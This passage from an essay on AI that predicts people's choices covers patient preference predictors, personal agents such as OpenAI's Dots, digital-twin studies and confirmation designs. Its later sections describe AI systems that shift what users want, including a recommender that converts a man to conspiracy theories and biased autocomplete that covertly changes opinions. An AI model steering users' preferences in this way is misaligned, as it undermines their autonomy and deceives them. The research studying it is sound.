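This is an improvement, but perhaps a small one. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% of people wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, a model that always predicted yes would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best model added around seven percentage points. The advantage over partners may also depend on how one counts partners who said they did not know. The hosts of Code & Cure, a podcast about medical AI, recalled the partners' accuracy as around 58%. Meier and colleagues found that 27.3% of partners answered wrongly, which would leave about 15% who did not know. Partners who gave an answer would then have been right about two times in three, nearly as often as the best model. This rough calculation combines two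 overlapping samples, but it suggests that the model would be most useful to partners who do not know what the patient would want.

### Predicting from a person's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a large language model adapted to one person. Engineers would fine-tune a general model, meaning they would train it further on text by or about the patient. This could include emails, blog posts, social media activity, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. A more ambitious version would add the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or her choices in a game designed to show how she makes trade-offs. After she lost capacity, her relatives could also contribute answers. Engineers could give medical material more weight than, say, shopping history by training the model on it more times.

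The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how certain she would be, and how strongly she would feel about it. It would also estimate how she would want others to make the decision, for example whether she would want her family involved. In S's case, it might predict from her own writing that she would want to stay on the feeding tube, even though most women like her would not.

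Earp and colleagues call the P4 hypothetical, and Earp told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that it was "still mostly theoretical", although they were working on a prototype. Their main evidence that it could work is that language models fine-tuned on several philosophers' writings have imitated their style and arguments. This is weak evidence that a model could predict whether a philosopher would want a feeding tube, because that is a very different task from imitating how he argues.

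The closest tests so far gave a language model a few of a person's choices and asked it to predict another. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was about 70% accurate in two experiments. In a third, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a follow-up that Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues presented in May 2026, tested whether GPT-4 could tell people with different preferences apart. Each of 605 simulated patients made six choices between two donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted one of the choices correctly for 75.5% of patients after seeing one other choice, and for 80.0% after seeing five. Its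 average reported confidence was close to its accuracy, at about 76 and 79 out of 100 respectively.

Later models may well do better, but the patients in the follow-up were synthetic. A statistical model of real patients' answers had generated their choices, so each had fixed preferences. The kidney choices they had made were also very similar to the one GPT-4 had to predict. A hospital deciding for S has her emails and perhaps a remark she once made about a film, which is a much weaker basis for predicting whether she would want to be fed through a tube.

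| Tool | Input | Training | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient preference predictor | Demographic facts, possibly health and values | Statistical model fitted to a population survey | Probability that the patient would want a treatment | Starke and colleagues tested a first machine-learning version on CPR |
| P4 | The person's writing, records and past answers | Language model fine-tuned on them | Likely choice, its certainty and strength, and who should decide | Proposal |
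| GPT-4 with sample choices | A few earlier choices of the same kind | None beyond GPT-4's original training | Predicted choice and a confidence score | Cheng and colleagues tested it on choices such as which donor kidney to accept |

Testing a tool on real unconscious patients is harder still. At Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, the researcher Ahmad is developing models that use injury severity, medical history, earlier medical choices and demographics. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reports that the project was still conceptual and that he hoped for models that are right about two-thirds of the time. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can say afterwards whether it was correct. Patients who recover probably differ from those who do not, and someone who is glad to be alive may misremember what she would have said. So even a tool that did well on this test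 might do worse for patients like S.

### Group statistics and the patient's reasons

In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared the use of survey-based predictors to a problem in law. Suppose a bus knocks someone down, nobody sees which company it belongs to, and one company runs 80% of the buses in town. That company is 80% likely to be responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. Sharadin argued that anyone who objects to bare statistics in court should also worry about using them to decide for a patient. Another critic, Stephen John, held that decisions for a patient should use only the kinds of evidence and reasons she would have considered herself. S is unlikely to have reasoned that she should refuse the tube because most women of 26 would refuse it.

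E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler replied in 2022 that objections of this kind give no reason to reject a predictor. There is a good case for their conclusion. John confuses a patient's reasons for her preference with other people's evidence about what it is. If S would have refused the tube because she dreaded dependence, that remains her reason even if her doctors learned of the refusal from a survey. Relatives rely on generalisations too, as when they infer that a devout man would refuse an abortion drug or a blood product because other members of his church do. Doctors also differ from a court in an important way. A court that lacks good evidence can dismiss the case and leave things as they are, but doctors who lack good evidence about S still have to feed her or stop, so refusing to use statistics only means deciding on some other basis, which may be worse.

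But the critics are right that something is missing from a model that uses only facts such as age and sex. Like the hospital that treated its hundred patients by age, it could be right about most people without tracking anyone's preference.

Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to answer this objection, since its predictions would come from the patient's own words. Whether those predictions would follow her preferences depends on how the model used her words. A model can often guess a person's age and sex from how she writes, and might predict her treatment choice from that. It would then be treating her as a typical member of her group, even if it had a lot of personal information about her. According to Code & Cure, age, sex and other basic facts predicted people's answers better than their personal values did in Starke and colleagues' study, though only the third model in that study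 had information about those values.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a dilemma for the proposal. Such a dilemma might arise for S. If she had written clearly about feeding tubes, her family could read what she wrote and would not need a model to interpret it. If she had written only about holidays and work, it is unclear what the model could find there. The P4 would be most useful in between, where the evidence is real but scattered over thousands of messages that nobody has time to read. Even then, it might be better for the P4 to find the relevant passages than to give a verdict, because the family could judge for themselves whether a joke about "pulling the plug" was meant seriously.

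### Who should decide

Some patients care about who makes the decision as well as which treatment they get. Jakob Mainz objects to preference predictors for this reason. A man might prefer that his daughter decide for him, even if she would sometimes make a mistake that a computer would avoid.

There is some evidence that many patients want their surrogates to decide for them. In *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a pooled analysis of four studies estimated that about 54% preferred this, with a confidence interval from 17% to 90%. One study had reported only 2%, and without it the estimate rose to 71%. But patients can want a surrogate to decide and also want the surrogate to have good information. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* says that earlier research had found strong support for predictors among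 patients. It also reports that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea when interviewed. But they thought surrogates should decide how to use the prediction, and some worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care.

Substituted judgment can accommodate the man who trusts his daughter. If he would have chosen to leave the decision to her, it should be left to her, whatever she then decides. Earp and colleagues accept this, and want the P4 to predict how patients would want the decision made as well. That is an odd solution for someone who does not want a computer involved, since a computer would first have to predict his objection. It would be simpler to add a question about this to the forms on which competent people name a surrogate. People are more likely to know how they want the decision made than what they would want after an illness they have never had.

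### Whether to aim at accuracy

Some surrogates do not try to predict what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that the five surrogates who would not use a predictor had decided based on the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. Some of surrogates' apparent inaccuracy may therefore reflect disagreement with the rule that they should choose what the patient would have chosen.

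These surrogates may have a point. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a P4 became very accurate, families and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow it, and could no longer turn to what they thought best for the patient. This would be especially bad if the prediction rested on a preference the patient had formed in ignorance or was likely to revise. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, told Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could give the AI some weight and need not follow it blindly. That is reasonable as long as hospitals keep to it, but a relative who has to explain why she overruled a computer with a good record is under pressure she would not otherwise face.

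The effect on relatives matters in its own right. Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates in 2011 and found, as HealthDay reported, that many suffered emotionally for months or years after making a decision. A prediction might relieve a husband who would otherwise feel that he alone had chosen his wife's death, but it could also make things harder for him if he believes the prediction is wrong.

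Even someone who cares only about the patient's preferences should consider how bad each possible mistake would be, not just how accurate the decisions are, because the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Let p be the probability that a patient wants life support, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is k times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected harm is then pk if the doctors withhold it and 1 − p if they give it, so they should give it whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + k). If k is 3, they should treat anyone with more than a 25% chance of wanting treatment. They would be wrong about many more patients than if they followed the likelier answer, but their mistakes would do less harm. For some patients k is below 1, because what they fear most is years of being kept alive. The doctors should therefore learn the right value of k from the patient too, if they can. A predictor that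 gave only a yes or no would hide the fact that someone had to choose a value for k.

### When the patient cannot be asked

None of these tools is very accurate, and even the relatives who predict best make serious mistakes. Substituted judgment is still defensible because S can't decide for herself, so her family takes away no control she could still use when they try to decide as she would have. She would also have no control if the decision followed the doctors' values, the family's own values or a general policy. Substituted judgment at least gives her preferences a chance to affect the decision. A defender of freedom as control can therefore support it without accepting that it makes her free.

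A prediction also has to meet a lower standard when the patient is unconscious. A tool that is right about 70% of patients is worth consulting if relatives are right about 65% and the tool adds something they did not know. If the patient is awake, the tool has to be compared with her own answer. She may be uncertain, badly informed or likely to change her mind, but her doctors can explain the survival rates and ask again tomorrow. If they used a prediction instead, they would have a 30% chance of getting her wishes wrong, and would also take away a decision she was able to make.

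The defence applies only while the patient cannot choose. Many patients lose capacity for a few days, or can understand some decisions but not others. If a sedated man is likely to wake on Thursday and an operation can safely wait until then, his doctors have no good reason to predict on Tuesday what he would say. With a good predictor, doctors could be tempted not to wait, particularly when beds are short.

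## AI that predicts choices and acts on them

Doctors have to predict what S would choose because she cannot tell them. Personal AI agents make similar predictions for people who are awake and could answer a question in seconds. Nora, for example, has an agent that can read her email and calendar and reply for her. She has declined the last twelve invitations to a committee that meets on Thursday evenings. When the thirteenth arrives, she is busy on a train, and the agent declines it. If she would have declined too, she has effective freedom in Sen's sense and the agent has saved her some trouble, but unlike S, she could have decided for herself.

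### What agents can do in late 2026

OpenAI and Meta both launched agents of this kind in September 2026. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. They have been available to people who pay $20 a month since 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta says its agent, Muse, proactively helps people meet their goals (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Both products can access users' emails, logins and calendars, and some agents also read phone notifications (Parvez, 2026, compares the two in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

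A proactive agent may still need permission. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported at the launch that Dots keep working after the user closes the chat but ask for approval before sensitive actions. When a Dot shops with ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, the user reviews the items and total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. For other tasks, users choose what the agent may do alone, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. So if Nora had allowed it, her agent could decline a meeting without asking her, but she would have to approve the purchase of a gift through Wallet.

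### From Nora's calendar to a declined meeting

The agent starts with data about Nora, such as the twelve refusals in her calendar. The calendar does not show that she refused because nobody else could pick up her son on Thursdays. In Sen's notation, each refusal is x/S, the choice of option x from the set S, and the calendar records only x. If her options change, her past refusals are a poor guide to what she would choose now. Some of the data may not be about her choices. Her husband may shop through her account, and after the agent has declined ten meetings by itself, the calendar will show 22 refusals. Unless the developers mark those ten as the agent's, its own guesses will count as evidence of what Nora wants.

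A language model then combines these data with what it has learned from text by millions of other people. When it has little data about her, its prediction depends mostly on what people in general, or people of her age and profession, would do. The prediction may well match her preference, but it tracks her preference no better than the hospital that decided by age tracked its patients' preferences.

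The agent can also predict the wrong thing. In most weeks, what Nora usually does, what she would say if the agent asked her now, and what would be best for her are the same, so nobody may notice which of them the agent is predicting. In some weeks she has no settled preference and would want to see the agenda first.

The agent can predict a choice correctly and still carry it out badly. It might decline the whole series of meetings when Nora wanted to skip one, or send the chair a curt refusal that she would never have written. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. These can stop actions Nora has forbidden, but she has not forbidden the agent to decline meetings, because she wants it to do so most weeks.

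Finally, Nora may correct the agent, but only if she notices the mistake in time. The chair may already have given her place to someone else. The correction can also make the agent's later predictions worse. If she accepts the invitation after all, the agent may start accepting every evening meeting, even though she only wanted to hear one speaker.

### Scoring a simulation against the person

Researchers have measured the prediction step mostly with surveys. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would, including 177 from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' backgrounds and attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then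 again two weeks later.

When Park and colleagues asked people the same questions twice, people repeated 81.25% of their answers, and the simulations matched 68.85% of their first answers. The researchers divided the second figure by the first to get 0.85, which became well known as "85% accuracy". But a simulation got only about 69 out of 100 questions right, compared with 27 for random guessing. Simulations given only a few demographic facts scored 0.71 on the same measure, or about 58 right out of 100.

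Comparing a model with people's own consistency is reasonable, because no model can predict a careless answer, but the resulting score can exceed 1. As in the earlier example of patients who seemed to change their minds, someone who gives the opposite of her settled view 10% of the time agrees with herself only 82% of the time. A model that always gave her settled view would match 90% of her answers, for a score of 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. So a simulation that scores 0.85 may fall short of the best possible score by more than 0.15.

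Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to hundreds of questions. They gave partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7% on questions they had not seen. People who answered the same questions twice matched their own earlier answers at 81.7%, so the ratio between the two scores is about 0.88. But because of the partial credit, random answers scored 59.2%. The twins' improvement over random answers was therefore a little over half as large as that of the people themselves.

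One question in the study shows how a good average can hide a serious failure. Participants considered a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Even if every twin that refused belonged to a person who refused, more than nine in ten of the people who refused had a twin that accepted. An agent that acted on these predictions would have vaccinated almost everyone, including almost all of the people who refused.

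### The average person and this person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the same twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely people were to apply for a job or share an article. It compared the twins with models given less information about each person.

| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
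| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers, with 1 for a perfect relationship and 0 for none. Hundreds of personal answers hardly improved accuracy but did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. If two similar people answer 2 and 4, a model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one on average, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

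*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, August 2026) reanalysed both sets of twins and two other datasets. It compared the models' predictions with a baseline that ignores the person and predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question. The baseline predicted better in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The hospital that treated all its patients also made the same choice for everyone, and it was right about 90% of them.

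They then subtracted the average answer to each question, which left how each person differs from other people on that question. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, participants had answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable between the two occasions. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from people who tended to answer everything higher or lower than others, and 55 came from how particular people felt about particular questions. Nora, for instance, may decline more meetings than her colleagues but never miss the one about the school garden. A person's own earlier answer to a question captured 58% of the question-specific variation, and the twin captured about 10%.

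The twins did use some information about each person. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between people in the data from the 19 studies, the already weak relationship between predictions and actual answers nearly vanished. But demographic facts alone were enough to produce about half of that relationship. Training the models further on human answers made the predictions worse, because they became more varied without becoming more accurate about individuals.

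These results probably understate what newer models can do. Most of the twins ran on versions of GPT-4.1, and even the newest alternatives, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are well behind the best models of late 2026. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 survey answers as well as the interviews. In a comparison of 200 people, these simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. People agreed with themselves 80% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed more often with the generic simulation (75%) than with the person (61%). So with enough relevant information, a good model can do more than describe the average person.

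Accuracy seems to depend a great deal on how relevant the information is. The model in the revised study could see a person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins captured far more of people's individual views on policy questions than on other questions. But on five games played for real money, the new simulations did no better than predicting the average behavior for everyone. The games are closer to an agent's job than the surveys are, because participants made choices rather than describing their attitudes.

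An agent also works from emails and a calendar rather than 500 survey answers, and this material can be worse or better for prediction. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text they had written. In many cases the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default expectations, though a few models did better on some traits. On the committee question, however, Nora's agent has twelve of her own answers to almost the same question, and in Ahn and colleagues' study a person's earlier answer was by far the best predictor. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also notes some evidence that training on observed behaviour improves predictions of what people do next. Agents are therefore likely to be good at routine choices and much worse at new ones,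 such as a gift for somebody Nora has just met.

### The change-of-mind problem

Suppose that on the morning the thirteenth invitation arrives, Nora's sister phones and offers to pick up the boy on Thursdays. Nora then decides she wants to go to the committee. She doesn't write this down, and an hour later the agent declines the invitation for her.

The agent can see only Nora's record, so its decision depends on that record alone. If her preference changes but the record does not, the decision stays the same. A better model would not help, because no model can respond to a change that is missing from the record. The agent therefore follows the preference she had last week.

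Whether such an agent tracks Nora's preference depends on how we imagine her preferring something else. If she had always liked evening meetings, she would have accepted the earlier invitations and the agent would have accepted this one. In this sense it tracks her long-standing preference. But on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, we should keep history as it was until shortly before the choice. Her twelve refusals would then still be in the calendar, and the agent would decline even if she now wanted to go. By this test it fails to track her present preference even in the weeks when she doesn't change her mind, and it gets those weeks right because her preference happens to be the same as before.

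A high success rate can hide this, as with the hospital that treated everyone. If Nora wants to decline on 95 Thursdays out of 100, an agent that always declines is wrong on only five. But those are the weeks when she would most mind having someone else decide for her, because she has thought about the meeting and reached a new conclusion.

When people answer the same question differently at different times, survey researchers treat the difference as noise. Much of it probably is, but what counts as noise is less clear for an agent acting for someone. If Nora would accept today on a whim and decline tomorrow, her effective freedom today depends on the whim, which no model of her settled preferences can predict. *Twin-2K-500* and Park and colleagues' study also leave open how fast a simulation goes out of date. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' test did not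 follow the simulations and their subjects over time.

More data would help in some cases. If Nora's sister had texted instead of phoning, an agent that read the text might have worked out that Thursdays were now free. Developers could also give recent behaviour more weight, so that the agent adapted after one or two corrections, though it would then overreact when Nora went to a single meeting because a friend was speaking. But people often change their minds without leaving a trace. To make this rare, Nora would have to let the agent monitor her very closely, and it would be much simpler for the agent to ask her.

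### Asking, confirming and reversing

Designers can bring Nora's present preference back in at several points. The agent can act and report what it did, ask her when its confidence is low, ask her to confirm every action, or act and let her reverse it. To compare these, suppose the agent handles 100 invitations and would get 90 right. Its confidence is low on 20 of them, including 4 of the 10 it would get wrong. In the other 6, she has changed her mind or has a reason that is missing from her record, so its confidence is high. Answering a question takes her 15 seconds, reading a line of a report takes 3, and dealing with an invitation herself takes 30. If she can reverse decisions, she catches about two-thirds of the mistakes in time and spends 30 seconds correcting each one.

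| Design | Wrong decisions that stand | Nora's time | When her present preference makes a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and report | 10 | 5 minutes | Only for later invitations |
| Ask when confidence is low | 6 | 5 minutes | In the 20 cases where it asks |
| Act, report and allow reversal | 3 | 8.5 minutes | When she notices in time |
| Ask when confidence is low, allow reversal of the rest | 2 | 11 minutes | When it asks or she notices |
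| Confirm before acting | 0 | 25 minutes | Always, if she reads each request |
| Nora decides everything | 0 | 50 minutes | Always |

Reporting a decision does not by itself restore tracking for that decision. Nora learns from the report that she has missed a meeting, and if she complains, the agent may do better next time.

Asking only when confidence is low uses Nora's attention more efficiently, but it does little to catch changes of mind, even if the agent is well calibrated. An agent that is 95% confident every Thursday and right on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet it is just as confident on the 5% of Thursdays when she wants to go. It can still allow for how often she changes her mind. Let p be the probability that its choice matches hers, c the burden on her of answering a question, and L the harm if a wrong choice stands. The agent should ask whenever (1 − p)L > c, or equivalently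 p < 1 − c/L. If missing a meeting by mistake is 50 times as bad as answering a question, it should ask whenever it is less than 98% sure. But if Nora changes her mind without any detectable sign 5% of the time, it can never reasonably be more than 95% sure, so it should ask every time. If a mistake is only ten times as bad as a question, the threshold falls to 90%, and the agent can often go ahead.

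Confirmation restores tracking most fully, because nothing happens unless Nora agrees. It also gives her back control, because she makes the decision and the agent does the typing, which still halves her time. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Here the agent does nearly all of the work and the user still decides. But people who receive many requests for approval may start to approve them without reading. If Nora did this half the time, about five of the ten mistakes would get through, more than if the agent had acted first and let her reverse its actions.

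Being able to reverse the agent's actions gives Nora virtual control, like the woman whose friend does her shopping, but only if she notices a mistake and can do something about it. She can accept a meeting an hour after declining it, but she can't make the chair forget a rude email, and a refund doesn't help much once the wrong gift has reached her mother. A delay would make more actions reversible. If the agent held its replies until six o'clock and showed her a list at five, she could easily stop any of them. This wouldn't work for replies that someone needed sooner.

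Whether an agent should ask first or just let the user reverse its choice therefore depends on the action. For a routine meeting, reversal is enough, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. But an agent should ask before it resigns from the committee for her or spends a month's salary, however confident it is. OpenAI's approval step for purchases follows this pattern, though requiring a fingerprint for every small grocery purchase would take up more of the user's attention than the mistakes it prevents.

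Nora can also write a rule, such as "decline Thursday evenings unless my sister is free". This is her own decision, like a patient's advance directive, and it gives the agent the reason that her calendar left out. It can also go out of date, but Nora, unlike the patient, can still revise it. She could set it to expire at the end of each school term, when the agent would ask whether she still wanted it.

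## When the AI changes the preferences it follows

Nora's agent went wrong when her preferences changed without its knowledge. An agent can also change her preferences itself and then satisfy the new ones. Suppose she lets it organise dinner. Every evening it can order a takeaway or have groceries delivered for her to cook, and it always orders a takeaway. After some months she is out of practice at cooking, rarely thinks of it, and is pleased with what arrives.

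We can write this as pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ, aₜ), where pₜ is what Nora wants at time t and aₜ is what the agent does. For a simple f, suppose she would rather cook on q evenings in 100, and each month of takeaways reduces q by a sixth, so qₜ₊₁ = (5/6)qₜ. If q starts at 30, it is about 10 after six months. The takeaways matched her preference on 70% of evenings at the start and match it on about 90% after six months, although the agent has learned nothing about her.

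Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built this kind of update into a standard model of AI decision-making. The standard model has a fixed reward function, which scores the results of everything the system does. In the new model, the system's actions can change the reward function. In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0.

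This can happen without anyone intending to manipulate him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective. A shorter planning horizon would protect the man in the example, but it would not solve the problem in general. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes users' trust only later, so a system with a short horizon has an incentive to use it.

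### Better prediction or a changed preference

A developer who sees only that matches have risen from 70% to 90% cannot tell whether the agent has got better at predicting people or has changed them. An experiment could show which. Suppose a lottery gives 1,000 of 2,000 people the dinner agent. In January, before anyone uses it, researchers describe 100 evenings to each person, such as a wet Tuesday after a long meeting, and ask whether they would rather cook or have a takeaway. On average, people choose the takeaway for 70 of the evenings. In July the researchers ask both groups again.

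| What happened | Agent's matches with users' July answers | Agent's matches with their January answers | Takeaway evenings, users in July | Takeaway evenings, comparison group in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learned when people like to cook | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| The agent changed what people want | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Something else did, such as cheaper takeaways | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |

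The researchers can use the January answers to check whether the agent has become better at prediction, because a better predictor would match more of them too. They need the comparison group to find out why people's preferences changed. The causes would probably be mixed. If users went from 70 takeaway evenings to 85 while the comparison group went from 70 to 75, the agent would account for about ten of the fifteen extra evenings.

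These are averages, however, so an agent that made half its users keener on takeaways and the other half equally less keen would leave the average unchanged. Nora also could not learn from the experiment whether she herself would have given up cooking anyway.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They scored each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random.

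| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also trained on the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender looks best by users' current preferences but is the worst of the three by either of the other standards. This shows that the loop can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately built an incentive to change people into the simulation. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, and the long-term recommender moved users towards those preferences. A recommender can therefore predict people better by changing them, which makes the two causes harder to separate than in the dinner experiment.

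### Why the changed person passes the test

In July, Nora would choose a takeaway if the choice were hers, so by Sen's test she has effective freedom. Lewis's account of counterfactuals gives the same answer, because the history it holds fixed includes six months of takeaways.

Pettit's stricter conditions do not help either. If Nora asked for groceries tonight, the agent would order them, so the outcome tracks her preference. Unlike Berlin's prisoner, she could still get the option she no longer wants. Content independence restricts how the outcome depends on her preference, but it does not restrict what shapes that preference.

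Philosophers have long worried about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The man who came to prefer farming after a government banned medical education is another example. In these cases the options shrink first and the preferences follow, so anyone who looks at the options can see what went wrong. Looking at Nora's options would not reveal a problem, because she has as many as before.

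This is awkward for Sen, who rejected utility as a measure of advantage partly because deprived people learn to want little. A measure of freedom that depends on what a person would choose is open to the same objection. Sen could look at her capability instead, but that would show no loss, at least until she forgot how to cook. His examples do not raise the problem because the people deciding have little opportunity to change the preference. An unconscious man cannot be persuaded to want a treatment, and people already dislike malaria before a government acts against it.

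### Being informed, drifting and being steered

An agent can change what Nora wants in very different ways. It might inform her, for example by telling her, correctly, that her favourite takeaway contains three times as much salt as she thought. If she then wants it less often, she has changed her mind because of a fact she could check, and she would have had no reason to change it if the fact had been different.

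A person's preferences drift if she gets used to takeaways simply because her AI agent keeps ordering them. Perhaps the agent orders them because they are easy to order, and would do so even if they had no effect on her tastes.

She is steered if the agent orders takeaways *because* they change her tastes. This is true even if the agent has no intention in any human sense, as long as training favoured takeaways because people who have stopped cooking are easier to satisfy. Without that effect, the agent would have behaved differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a similar process, in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want.

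An agent can also steer people with true information, for instance by mentioning the salt in home cooking but never the salt in takeaways. People can also mistake bad information for good information. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an answer from an AI with a built-in bias. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. They knew they were changing their answers but didn't realize they had poor grounds for doing so.

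### Experiments on users' views and values

The clearest evidence that AI can change people's views without their noticing comes from writing assistants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to favour testing. On a five-point scale, those who saw suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position afterwards than those who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text.

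A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect. If the arguments alone had persuaded people, the list should have worked about as well, although people may read a list less carefully than text that appears as they type. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant put less effort into retrieving ideas from memory and more into evaluating and developing the assistant's ideas, which may explain the difference.

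The second experiment had both safeguards from the dinner example. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, and a control group wrote without AI. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. Most of those who saw biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

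*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from an earlier experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. But in all three experiments the researchers chose the direction of the AI's bias, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. An opinion about fracking is also quite different from a preference about how to spend one's evenings.

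An AI can also shift people's preferences without being deliberately biased. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. In three of the four conditions, participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. The control group read a fixed list of AI-generated considerations. Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to an AI gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. This difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI.

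This looks like drift. Even a brief effect may matter because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, the values active at the moment of a decision best predict it. If Nora's agent discusses a job offer with her and then asks what she wants, her answer may partly reflect the conversation, though asking is still better than guessing. Deliberate influence may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements shifted them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

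### Real conversations with Claude

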